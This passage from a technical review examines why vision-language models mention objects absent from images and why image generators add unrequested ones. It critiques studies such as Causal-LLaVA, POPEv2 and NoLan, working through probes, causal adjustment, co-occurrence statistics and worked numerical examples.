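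*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) provides direct evidence that correlations in the data, and not just chance, determine which concepts overlap. The researchers trained ten small models on each type of data and compared the cosines between classes across the ten. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the cosines from two separately trained models had an average correlation of 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.25 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 when they were correlated throughout. Because the researchers controlled the correlations, this is causal evidence about the models' geometry, though not about made-up objects.

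### Correlated factors in images

Träuble, Creager and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with images in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020). They trained 4,260 variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers, called codes, and reconstruct the image from them. Disentanglement aims for each code to capture one property of the image. The researchers trained the models on artificial scenes in which they made two properties correlate, such as an object's size and the viewing angle.

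Correlation in the training data works against disentanglement in models trained with the usual objective, which assumes that their codes are independent. If one code held size and another held angle, the model would assign probability to every combination of the two, including combinations that never occur in training. A model that mixes the two properties in its codes can match the training data better. There is a proof that, under certain assumptions, a model can match correlated data perfectly only if its codes are entangled.

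The experiments agree with the proof, but the size of the effect varied between image collections. Träuble and colleagues scored how hard it was to separate two properties. In the scenes with correlated size and angle, that pair scored 0.38 at the strongest correlation, 0.13 at the weakest and 0.08 with none. The median for the other pairs was about 0.09 throughout. In two other collections, the correlated pair scored only 0.17 and 0.20 at the strongest correlation, against medians of 0.13 and 0.16 for the other pairs.

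Entanglement had not destroyed the information. Using 100 labelled images, the researchers fitted a linear correction that reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 reduced it only slightly further, to 0.15. One of the entangled models could also reconstruct combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. These results support the point of the two-vector example, that a reader that accounts for the mixture can recover much of what a naive reader confuses. But the linear correction sometimes failed for properties with no natural order, such as colour, and the kinds of object in a photograph have no natural order either.

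Separation can mean either that two concepts are stored in statistically independent parts of a model's internal state or that their directions are at right angles. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no model can achieve the first for correlated properties, even with full labels. If one part accurately records airplanes and another accurately records birds, the two parts will be correlated whenever airplanes and birds are. Their directions can still be at right angles. A sensible goal is therefore that among images that all contain a bird, or all lack one, the bird part does not vary with the airplane part, which the paper calls conditional independence.

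### Causal-LLaVA: clusters around a dining table

Hu and colleagues applied these ideas to made-up objects in *Causal-LLaVA*. They computed LLaVA's average internal vector for each kind of object and compared the vector for "dining table" with those for the ten objects that most often appear with it. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the vectors vary most, then plotted the vectors along the first few.

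The plots show the following pattern for "dining table" and its companions:

| Stage | Arrangement in the plots |
|---|---|
| After the frozen vision encoder | Barely clustered |
| After the projector | Tightly clustered |
| Language model, layers 1 to 15 | Still clustered |
| Language model, around layer 30 | More dispersed |
| Language model, layer 40 (the last) | Entangled again |

Plots for "car" look similar, and so do plots of the vectors for the words. Hu and colleagues take the plots as evidence that co-occurrence entangles the objects and so leads the model to make up objects. They think the problem starts in the projector, which would fit the finding in *NoLan* (2026) that LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder can often judge correctly whether an object is present when the full model gets it wrong.

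The evidence for the conclusion is weaker than the wording suggests. Hu and colleagues describe a "strong correlation" between the clustering and the co-occurrence counts, but they report no correlation coefficient or distances between the vectors. The plots centre on two objects with ten companions each, although they could have calculated the correlation over all 3,160 pairs of COCO's 80 objects. A PCA plot also leaves out most of the dimensions, so two points can be close in the plot but far apart in the full space.

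Another problem is that Hu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the averages for their plots. For the object vectors used in their remedy, they averaged 5,000 examples from LLaVA's training data. If they averaged all the image vectors from pictures with a table, the average would include chairs too. Suppose a model keeps "table" and "chair" at right angles, and 70% of the pictures with each object also contain the other. The averages are then proportional to t + 0.7c and 0.7t + c, where t and c are the two directions. Their cosine is 1.4/1.49, or about 0.94, even though the model hasn't entangled the objects. Averaging only over the part of the picture that shows the object would reduce this problem but not remove it, because attention mixes information from different parts of the image.

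Mixed averages probably don't explain everything, since they should also have produced clusters in the vision encoder's output. But PCA shows only the largest differences, and in that output these may have little to do with which objects appear together. If so, the projector could have made an existing pattern visible without creating it.

Even if the clusters are real, they may not come from co-occurrence in LLaVA's image data. The projector has to produce vectors that the language model can use, and the language model had learned that "table" and "chair" are related before it was trained on any images. The objects are also alike as indoor furniture or tableware. Prieto and colleagues found that related items can be close together without any correlation in the data. They trained a small network to predict which of two American cities lay further north, south, east or west, and it arranged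 the cities like a map even though no pair appeared more than once.

*Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning* (2026) offers a better measurement. It builds vectors directly from the co-occurrence counts of three image collections, including COCO, and uses a standard similarity score to compare their arrangement with the arrangement of vectors inside a vision model. Applying this to each layer of LLaVA would test the claimed correlation, and retraining LLaVA on data with altered counts would test whether co-occurrence causes the overlap.

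### The causal-adjustment modules

The remedy of Hu and colleagues starts from the idea of a confounder, a factor that influences both the input and the output and so creates an association between them. To remove its effect, they use a formula from causal inference called the backdoor adjustment. Normally, the probability of an output Y given an input X is

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X)

where the sum is over the values z of the confounder. The adjustment replaces the last factor with the overall frequency of z:

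P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

Suppose 80% of airplane pictures show open sky, compared with 20% of all pictures. A model mentions birds in 12% of airplane pictures with open sky and in 2% of those without it. Its ordinary rate for airplane pictures is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%. The adjusted rate uses the share of all pictures that show open sky, which gives 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%. The adjustment removes the part of the association that comes from airplanes usually being in the sky. It doesn't necessarily make the model more accurate on ordinary airplane pictures, where the sky is real evidence of birds.

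Hu and colleagues treat other common objects as the confounders. An exact calculation would have to go through all of them for every prediction, so they use an approximation that averages the confounders first and puts the average through the model once. In practice, they add a term to the projector:

output = P(v) + softmax( v(CWₖ)ᵀ / √d ) · CWᵥ · Wₒ

Here v is a vector from the vision encoder, P is the original projector, and d is the dimension of the vectors. C is a table with one average vector for each kind of object, and Wₖ, Wᵥ and Wₒ are learned matrices. The added term uses cross-attention, as text-to-image models also do, to mix in object vectors from the table. A similar module in the last layer of the language model uses two tables, one for images and one for text.

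The module does not quite carry out the adjustment, because it calculates each confounder's weight from the input, while the formula's weights are the same for every input. Hu and colleagues do this to keep the added term from becoming a fixed vector, but it restores the dependence on X that the formula removes. The module is better understood as an extra pathway that gives the model access to average object vectors, and how the model uses them depends on training.

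### What separating the clusters achieved

In the plots of the modified model, "dining table" and its companions begin to separate after the projector and are far apart by layer 40. The effect on made-up objects was much smaller. Each cell of the table gives the score for the ordinary model and then for the modified one, in percent:

| Model | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Recall | POPE, popular | POPE, adversarial |
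|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 33.0 → 30.9 | 9.5 → 9.2 | 65.6 → 65.9 | 67.15 → 67.92 | 67.21 → 67.48 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 30.3 → 28.2 | 8.7 → 8.5 | 65.9 → 66.1 | 74.09 → 75.21 | 70.07 → 70.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 52.1 → 51.4 | 14.9 → 14.8 | 79.4 → 79.9 | 86.13 → 86.65 | 84.21 → 84.55 |

All the changes are in the right direction, and recall rose slightly, so the models didn't improve by mentioning fewer real objects. But the modified 7B LLaVA still produced about 94% as many captions with made-up objects as the original, and the modified LLaVA-1.5 nearly 99% as many. Hu and colleagues give a single result for each model with no margin of error, and a change as small as 0.7 points could be due to chance. They also changed the batch size and learning rate in the first training stage of the modified original LLaVA, so the modules may not be responsible for the whole difference.

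The POPE scores are harder to reconcile with the explanation. If the modules worked by weakening co-occurrence, they should help most in the adversarial setting, where the questions are about objects that often appear with those in the image. In all three models, they helped slightly less there than in the popular setting. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, the gap between the two settings grew from 1.92 to 2.10 points.

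When Hu and colleagues tested the modules separately in the 7B LLaVA, the projector module lowered CHAIR-s from 33.0 to 31.9, while the language-model module lowered it only to 32.7. This gives some support to their view that the projector matters more. In another test, one version of the module cut CHAIR-s from 29.5 to 16.1 after the first training stage, but recall fell from 50.4 to 17.5 and CHAIR-i rose from 8.6 to 24.2.

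There are at least two possible reasons the plots changed so much more than the errors. The later layers may already have corrected for most of the overlap, as in the two-vector example, so that removing it made little difference. Or the plots may measure something other than the overlap that causes the errors. If each image vector mostly attends to its own object in the table, the module adds a different vector to each kind of object, which would separate the averages even if the original information stayed just as mixed.

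### Overlap with language instead of with other objects

A competing explanation also starts with the projector but does not depend on particular pairs of objects. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that the projector makes image vectors too similar to text vectors in general. They applied PCA to the vectors of training captions and found that the leading directions were nearly the same for different collections of text. Image vectors also had large components along these directions. To remove them, Saini and colleagues subtract the projection:

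v′ = v − Σ [ (v − m) · kᵢ ] kᵢ

Here v is an image vector, m is the average text vector, and the kᵢ are the leading text directions. The method needs no further training.

In images that contain a dining table but none of the things that usually appear with one, such as people, cups and bottles, removing the text directions reduced the rate at which the model made up those things by more than half on average. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-s fell from 52.8 to 45.6, about ten times the drop in *Causal-LLaVA*, which started from almost the same score. More cautious captions may explain part of this drop, since recall also fell, from 77.9 to 75.1. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, CHAIR-s fell from 35.2 to 29.8 while recall rose slightly, from 67.1 to 67.5.

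These results suggest that the overlap between images and language in general matters more than the distance between the vectors of individual objects. They don't rule out a role for co-occurrence, because the language side of the model has its own associations between tables and cups. Saini and colleagues claim that the removed directions carry no information about the image. If so, those directions can't specifically cause cups to appear beside tables, because a signal that is the same for every image can't indicate which images contain a table. Either the directions carry some information about the scene, or removing them makes the model rely less on its language prior in general, which reduces made-up cups as one of its effects.

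## How an absent object gets into a caption

For LLaVA-1.5-7B to write "birds" in a caption for a picture of an airplane over water, that word has to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary at some step. Several parts of the model contribute to the score, so overlap between the vectors for "airplane" and "bird" is not enough by itself to put birds in the caption.

### From the picture to the word

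The vision encoder produces one vector for each small patch of the picture. These vectors can contain false evidence of birds, either because a speck looks like a bird or because CLIP's training never forced the encoder to separate airplanes from the birds that share captions with them. The encoder also mixes information between patches. *Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) reports that the image vectors with a strong influence on a vision-language model's answer often lie outside the region of the object in question. A vector from a patch of empty sky may therefore carry information about the airplane.

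Hu and colleagues argue that the projector moves the vectors of co-occurring objects closer together. If they are right, the vectors it produces for the airplane have a component in the direction of "bird".

In the language model, the image vectors come first, followed by the instruction and the reply. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the image positions hold no information about the question or the caption. Attention has to carry what they contain forward to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The internal state there is a running sum over the 32 layers:

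h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₂ + m₃₂)

Here e is the vector of the latest token, aₗ is what attention in layer l adds from the image and the text, and mₗ is what the layer's feed-forward network adds. The feed-forward network works on the information attention has gathered, so if the state represents an airplane and open sky, the network can add a component for "birds" that no earlier position contained.

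*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B makes up objects when it gives the image too little attention, using 5,000 COCO images. At most positions in a caption, made-up objects received as much image attention as real ones or more. Real objects received more on average, but attention to the image declines as a caption goes on, and made-up objects tend to come later. The model may therefore have been attending to the picture when it wrote "birds". Attention weights don't show what information the model took from the picture, though, and some image positions attract a lot of attention without providing useful evidence.

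Finally, the output layer multiplies the state, after rescaling it, by a stored vector u for each token:

score(w) = u(w) · h

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because h is a sum, each score is also a sum, and the score for "birds" adds support from the picture to support from the text.

The caption that Shi and colleagues printed shows why the preceding text can determine which object is named next. Its second paragraph opens "In addition to the airplane, there are several", which has to be followed by another object, although the picture shows little else. Suppose only three words fit, and the preceding text gives them the invented scores below. The picture shows none of the three objects, so it lowers each score by 5.

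| Word | Score from the text | Probability from the text alone | Probability after the picture lowers all three by 5 | Probability if overlap also adds 2 to "birds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 3 | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| boats | 2 | 24% | 24% | 5% |
| clouds | 1 | 9% | 9% | 2% |

The picture's evidence makes no difference, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. It would help if a word for something in the picture, such as "ripples", also fitted the sentence. Otherwise the language prior determines which absent object is named, and any overlap between airplanes and birds increases the lead that "birds" already has.

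This partly explains how a program that always picks the most likely word can add birds even if only 10% of airplane pictures contain them. A picture is more likely to have no birds than to have some, but once the caption says "there are several", the model has to name an object, and birds may be the most likely one even at 10%. On this account, the mistake begins when the model writes "In addition to", before it has chosen what to add.

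The opening words and the word "birds" may instead have a common cause, an internal signal for birds that the model had before it started the sentence. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as confounding. The model's internal estimate of which objects are present affects both the words it has written and the word it writes next, so the probability of "birds" after the opening words overstates their effect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by inserting the opening words into captions that the model would have ended sooner.

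### After the first mention

Once the model has written "birds", the word becomes part of the input for every later step. The airplane caption then describes where the birds are flying and mentions them again in its closing sentence. Ordinary decoding never checks earlier words against the picture, so the first mention can lead to the later ones.

One made-up object can also lead to another. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a model that has written "knife" then has "fork" in its internal state, whether or not the picture shows a fork. They report that a probe of LLaVA's internal beliefs about objects supports this. Their formal model fits the example less well because it assumes that the image fixes those beliefs for the whole caption.

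Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, measured how strongly a mention in the text can affect a model. For each COCO image, they looked for an absent object whose PMI with the objects present was high, such as a baseball cap in a picture of a batter. They asked whether that object was in the picture, and also asked a question that took it for granted, such as which logo appears on the cap. The table shows how often each model correctly denied the object or rejected the assumption, on the images with COCO's own object labels:

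| Model | Random absent object | Absent object that often accompanies the scene | Question that assumes the second object is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |

The last column suggests that mentioning an object in the text can affect the model's answer more than the object's absence from the picture. The user wrote the text in this test, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat a user's words differently from its own. Asking about a logo also encourages the model to name one, so some of the drop may come from the form of the question.

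Khayatan and colleagues attribute the drop between the first two columns to learned co-occurrence rather than poor vision, because the models recognise real objects and reject random ones well. But the visual side of the model could also produce this drop, as with POPE's adversarial questions, so the result supports co-occurrence as a cause but doesn't show where in the model it arises.

### POPEv2 and the case against the output layer

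In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trace the error to the output layer, the model's last step. Their evidence starts with POPEv2, a test built from pictures in the models' training data. They drew 500 images at random from COCO's 2017 training set, which is often used to train vision-language models. In each image, they covered one object with a black rectangle, choosing objects that took up 5% to 25% of the picture and favouring rarer kinds. Human annotators checked that the object was no longer visible. The models then answered "Is there a … in the image?" for both the original and the masked pictures, 1,000 questions in all.

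| Model | Correct "yes" on the original | Correct "no" on the masked picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B still reported the hidden object about half the time. Larger models did no better, and the smallest Qwen2-VL model outperformed the rest of its family on the masked pictures. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024.

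A "yes" to a masked picture is not always a clear mistake. If a leash leads from someone's hand to a dog-sized black rectangle, a person might also conclude that it hides a dog. The rectangle unnaturally marks the missing object's position and approximate size, and shadows and other traces of the object remain visible outside its edges. POPEv2 also has no matching questions about absent objects that don't suit the scene, so we can't tell from its scores alone how much of the error comes from co-occurrence.

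Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on COCO validation images, which LLaVA-1.5 had not seen, and the model's F1 score was higher. They conclude that the model makes up more objects in images it has seen before. However, they show this comparison only as a chart and for a single model. F1 also combines performance on the original and masked images, so the difference may not come from the masked ones.

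Even a real gap between familiar and new pictures would not be evidence that co-occurrence causes the errors, because a general association between leashes and dogs should cause as many errors on new pictures as on familiar ones. Worse performance on familiar pictures suggests that the model has memorized something about those particular pictures, such as that one of them contained a dog.

Another comparison makes simple memorisation a less likely explanation. Li and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 write new captions for images from its training data. The training captions contained almost no made-up objects, but the new ones contained many. A model that had memorised its training captions would have reproduced them. Li and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 had instead overfitted to certain patterns in the data. These could include co-occurrence, but the comparison does not identify them.

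### What the dog probes measured

The evidence that implicates the output layer itself comes from a separate experiment with pictures of dogs. Li and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state to see what information it contains. They placed the probes after the vision encoder, after the projector and at layers 1, 16 and 32 of the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They trained the probes on seven-eighths of 7,000 COCO images, half of which contained dogs, and used the rest to select the best versions. They then tested the probes on 177 other pictures in which they had masked the dog.

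The probes on the image vectors were right 100% of the time at the earliest stage and 94.92% of the time (168 pictures) at the deepest. Probes on the text positions did better in the deeper layers. The model's own answers were right only 80.79% of the time (143 pictures). Li and colleagues conclude that the internal state contains the correct information but the output layer fails to put it into words.

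The correct answer was "no" for all 177 pictures, so a classifier that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. Li and colleagues selected the probes on pictures both with and without dogs, so the probes did not simply answer "no" every time. But a black rectangle could make a picture's vectors differ from those of an ordinary dog picture, and a probe could answer "no" for that reason. Testing the probes on masked pictures that still contained a visible dog would have checked for this.

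The probes and the output layer also worked from different information. Each probe averaged the vectors from many positions, while the output layer receives only the vector from the last position. If attention fails to carry the evidence to that position, the probe can succeed while a properly working output layer fails. Training a probe on that last vector would give a better comparison. Even then, the probe could succeed by using information that the rest of the model ignores.

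There is a further difficulty with blaming the output layer for wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. It chooses "yes" over "no" when

(u(yes) − u(no)) · h > 0

The two stored vectors are the same whether the question is about a dog, a bird or a boat. The output layer can favour "yes" in general, but nothing in these vectors links birds to airplanes, so earlier layers must already have combined the object in the question with the contents of the picture. A dog probe has an easier task because it only has to learn a direction that separates dogs from everything else.

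Captions are different because the output layer has a separate vector for "birds", which can overlap with the internal signal for an airplane. Li and colleagues averaged the scores a model gave object words while captioning a picture of a person, a bed and a remote control. Among words for absent objects, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than words with weaker links to the remote. They interpret this as co-occurrence bias in the output layer. But each score is a product of the word's stored vector and the model's internal state, so a high score for "TV" could come from either one. Comparing the same words on pictures without a remote would show whether "TV" tends to score high anyway.

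Li and colleagues reduced the errors by retraining only the output layer. This does not show that the errors began in that layer, because lowering the score of "birds" at the last step would reduce them no matter what made the score too high.

### The case for and against the vision encoder

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They tested the parts of LLaVA separately on POPE. To test the language model, they replaced each picture with a written list of its objects. They tested CLIP with sentences of the form "There is a dog in the image", naming one present and one absent object for each picture, and measured how accurately it matched the text to the picture.

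| System and input | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B with the picture | 87.42% | 86.63% | 85.13% |
| Its language model with the list | 100% | 100% | 99.67% |
| LLaVA-13B with the picture | 91.33% | 88.33% | 84.33% |
| Its language model with the list | 99.67% | 99.67% | 99.33% |
| CLIP with the picture | 83.33% | 87.30% | 86.00% |

Jing and colleagues conclude that the language model is reliable when it gets correct information, so the errors must come from the encoder or the projector. Their experiment shows that associations between objects don't override clear written evidence. But checking whether "chair" is on a list is much easier than judging whether a set of image vectors represents a chair. A language model could check the list perfectly and still rely on its associations when judging the vectors.

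CLIP's scores are also weak evidence that the encoder is at fault. LLaVA-13B uses a CLIP encoder but did better than CLIP on random objects, so the encoder's output must contain information that CLIP's own matching procedure misses. LLaVA-13B was 7 points less accurate on co-occurring objects than on random ones, while CLIP was slightly more accurate on co-occurring objects. This would fit a co-occurrence problem that arises after the encoder, although the tasks differ and the drop in the 7B model is only about 2 points.

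*NoLan* appears to show more directly that the encoder is not at fault. It tested LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder on the questions from POPE's random setting that the full model had answered wrongly, by comparing each picture with the text "A photo of a [object]". The encoder was right 83.01% of the time, with 83.71% precision and 98.33% recall.

Those three figures also reveal the makeup of the questions. Let p be the share about objects that were really present, assuming that a "positive" is a present object. The encoder missed 1.67% of these. Its false alarms were 0.9833p × (1/0.8371 − 1), or about 0.191p. The two kinds of error must add up to the overall error rate:

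0.0167p + 0.191p = 1 − 0.8301

This gives p ≈ 0.82, so in about 82% of its wrong answers, LLaVA missed a real object. Answering "present" every time would have scored 82%, nearly as well as the encoder did. In the other 18%, LLaVA had made up an object, and the encoder correctly rejected it in only about 15% of those cases. The encoder often detects objects that LLaVA misses, but its poor result on made-up objects suggests that it is the source of those errors.

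*NoLan* also compares the model's output with and without the picture. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for correct ones. The researchers infer that the language prior dominates when the model errs. In one of their examples, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, and LLaVA-1.5-13B gives the number as seven whether or not it receives the picture. The averages are weaker evidence, because the picture could have changed the output less for wrong answers either because the language prior was strong or because the encoder supplied little evidence. And if most of the wrong answers were denials of real objects, the averages reveal little about made-up ones.

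Other studies test CLIP with whole captions. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024) used GPT to insert absent objects into captions or delete real ones, then checked whether CLIP gave the original caption the highest score. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) used the same test with a finer-grained score that parses the caption, and accuracy rose by up to 39.6% without any further training of CLIP. Part of CLIP's apparent failure to spot wrong captions therefore came from how researchers read its vectors. Versions of CLIP trained for the task still did considerably better, so the ordinary encoder has room for improvement.

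### Evidence from inside the language model

Information can be present between the encoder and the output layer without affecting the answer. *Vision language models are blind*, a 2024 study of simple geometric tasks, found that vision-language models did poorly on tasks such as counting the intersections of two lines, even though probes before and after the projector could solve such tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy.

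In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens with ordinary photographs. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 images. To look for evidence of the right answer, they passed the image vectors through the output layer and checked, for example, whether "red" ranked above other colours in the region of a red traffic light. They used small classifiers to combine these rankings across layers, and a separate probe to look for evidence of the object itself. The evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

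Since a probe can be wrong, they also calculated a lower bound by adding noise to the object:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence detected) / (share with none detected after adding noise)

The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, assuming the noisy pictures give a cautious estimate of how the probe behaves when the evidence is missing. Veikherman and colleagues then made the models attend more to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with detected evidence and 12% of the other errors, which suggests that the probe had found information the models could use.

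This result is evidence against a general failure of the output layer, because the researchers used that same layer to read the right answer from the image vectors. But they asked only about properties of objects that were in the picture. A model can find evidence of a red light in one part of the picture, but it has to use the whole scene to establish that there are no birds.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied absent objects by changing the internal parts directly. They put adversarial POPE questions to five models, including LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. After running a model normally, they ran it again with enough noise in the image vectors to reduce its accuracy to chance. They then restored one attention or feed-forward component at a time to its value from the normal run and measured

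effect = D(component restored) − D(noise only)

where D is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the incorrect one. Some components had more favourable effects when the model answered correctly, and others when it made up an object.

Weakening the components linked to made-up objects reduced those errors by 40% in LLaVA-1.6 and by up to 76% in the other four models, while lowering accuracy by no more than 2 points. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen components did not help. The LLaVA result is uncertain because the error rate fell from 5% to 3%, a difference of at most 8 answers in a test of 400. But together, the results from all five models are causal evidence that much of the error depends on processing before the output layer.

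The components that usually supported correct answers pushed towards the wrong answer when the model made up an object. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language prior had taken over these components. Yet the normal and noisy runs differed only in the image vectors, so the push must have depended on the picture. For example, a table in the picture could have provided false evidence of a chair. Some of this reversal is due to how the questions were selected, because the normal run answered all of them wrongly by definition.

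Most of this evidence comes from yes-or-no questions, which can't show how writing "there are several" commits a model to naming objects, or how one made-up object affects the rest of the caption.

### How overlap at the projector fits

Even if the overlap begins at the projector, probes can still find the right information later in the model. In the earlier two-vector example, the airplane alone produced a false bird reading, and reading along a corrected direction removed it. A linear probe trained on pictures with and without birds can learn that corrected direction. The language model's own layers may use something closer to the uncorrected reading, because they have to handle thousands of concepts at once. If so, the false bird reading still affects the model's output, even though the state contains enough information to rule out a bird.

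Jing and colleagues also trained linear probes before and after LLaVA-13B's projector to classify images. Accuracy fell only from 81.78% to 81.02% on CIFAR-100 and from 71.97% to 70.83% on ImageNet, so the projector loses little information. It could still bring related objects closer together, since a probe can learn to correct for that.

Jing and colleagues also found that the projected image vectors had a cosine of only 0.03 to 0.06 with the vectors of their captions, and concluded that the projector aligns images poorly with text. *From Pixels to Tokens*, a 2024 analysis, likewise suggests that the error comes partly from poor separation and alignment at the projector, and partly from an encoder that misses details. However, a low average cosine does not measure how much the vectors of particular objects overlap, so an airplane's vectors could still contain a small but misleading bird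 component.

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence that such components matter in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*. When they passed image vectors through the output layer, real objects received more confident scores than made-up ones. Removing the made-up objects' directions from the image vectors reduced hallucinations by up to 25.7% on COCO. Since they edited only the image vectors, some of the support for those objects must have come through those vectors. The edited vectors were inside the language model, so the unwanted component could have come from the encoder, the projector or the language model's layers before the edit.

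The projector could thus supply a weak false signal that later layers pass on and the text amplifies. In the three-word example, an extra 2 points raised the probability of "birds" from 67% to 94%, but "birds" was already the most likely word. If the sentence had been different, or the caption had ended after the first paragraph, the same 2 points might have had no visible effect.

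## How an unrequested object gets into a generated image

Many different images fit the prompt "an airplane in the sky", so a text-to-image model has to fill in the weather, the camera angle and everything else the prompt leaves open from what it learned in training. If it adds birds, there is no input image for them to contradict, as there is when a vision-language model reports birds in an empty sky.

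### From the prompt to the picture

If training has entangled the concepts of airplane and bird, the text encoder's vector for "airplane" may include a bird component. Cross-attention would then pass a little of that component to any part of the image that attends to the word, including patches of sky.

The random noise at the start of generation depends on a number called the seed. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (Betti, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the seed affects whether a model omits requested objects. Two versions of Stable Diffusion drew all four objects in a prompt only 27% and 31% of the time, but for 80% of the prompts, at least one of 11 seeds produced all four. Added objects probably depend on the seed too, so a single image is weak evidence of how a model handles a prompt.

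Co-occurrence most obviously affects a generated image during denoising. The noise estimate with the smallest squared error is an average over all the training images that could have produced the current latent and caption. At the start, these include nearly every airplane picture, with and without birds. Later, the noise may leave a dark speck in the sky. In the invented training set used earlier, a doubtful speck was about three times as likely to be a bird in an airplane picture as in an average one. The denoiser therefore moves the speck some way towards a bird, the next step starts from a more birdlike speck, and the bird becomes harder to undo. Similarly, once a captioning model has written "there are several", those words constrain what it writes next.

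A perfect image generator would still draw birds in about 10% of its airplane pictures if 10% of the airplane pictures in its training data contained birds and the captions didn't indicate which ones. That would accurately reproduce the data, whereas a captioning model would be wrong to assign a 10% chance to birds in a picture of a clear sky.

Most systems also apply classifier-free guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. During training, the program occasionally leaves out the caption, so that the model learns to denoise with and without one. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Alphabet*, left it out 10% of the time. At each step of generation, the program then combines both estimates:

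ε̂(zₜ, t, no prompt) + w × [ ε̂(zₜ, t, y) − ε̂(zₜ, t, no prompt) ]

With w = 1, this is the ordinary estimate for prompt y. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. In an idealised form, guidance gives each image a weight of

P(image) × P(caption | image)^w

so it favours images that strongly call for the caption. Whether that adds or removes birds depends on the captions. If people usually mention birds when they see them, a picture with birds is a poor match for "an airplane in the sky", and guidance works against it. If people never mention them, guidance has no reason to prefer an empty sky. Early in denoising, before a clear airplane has formed, guidance could even favour birds, because in the invented data a picture with birds is five times as likely as average to contain an airplane.

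Betti and colleagues decode a preview of the final image partway through generation, and if it shows that objects are missing, they restart with another seed. The same previews could show when unrequested birds appear, and whether a flock starts as a speck or is there from the first rough outline.

### When an unrequested object is an error

How serious a bird is depends on the wording of the prompt.

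| Prompt | Status of a bird in the image | What shows an error |
|---|---|---|
| "an airplane in the sky with no birds" | Forbidden | One image |
| "an airplane alone in an empty sky" | Contradicts the prompt | One image |
| "an airplane in the sky" | Not mentioned | The rate over many images |

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, argue that evaluations check whether requested objects appear but not what else a model adds. Their examples include oranges in "a bowl of apples" and a rider on "a horse". Their formal definition counts any objects in the image that the prompt does not name as a hallucination. This is too broad, because a street with cars needs a road surface, and probably buildings, and few people would want a model that left them out. Kasaei and Rohban concede that such additions can be plausible, and their position paper includes no measurements.

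Their wording contains a better test, since they worry that a horse might "consistently" appear with a rider. One rider is a reasonable way to complete the picture. A rider in 95 of 100 images would be a distortion if only 40 of 100 comparable photographs had one. Researchers call this bias amplification, and a simple measure of it is

amplification = P(object in generated image | prompt) / P(object in comparable training image)

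A value of 1 means the model reproduces the training data, and a higher value means it exaggerates them. A value of 1 can still be a problem, because someone designing an advertisement may not want a rider, however common riders are in photographs.

People can also judge the additions directly. *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (2024) used human ratings to set criteria for when an extraneous object is unreasonable. Annotators scored 12,000 images that three models generated from 1,000 prompts. Such ratings are closer to what users care about than a strict definition is, but what counts as reasonable then depends on the annotators.

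### Prompts that say "no birds"

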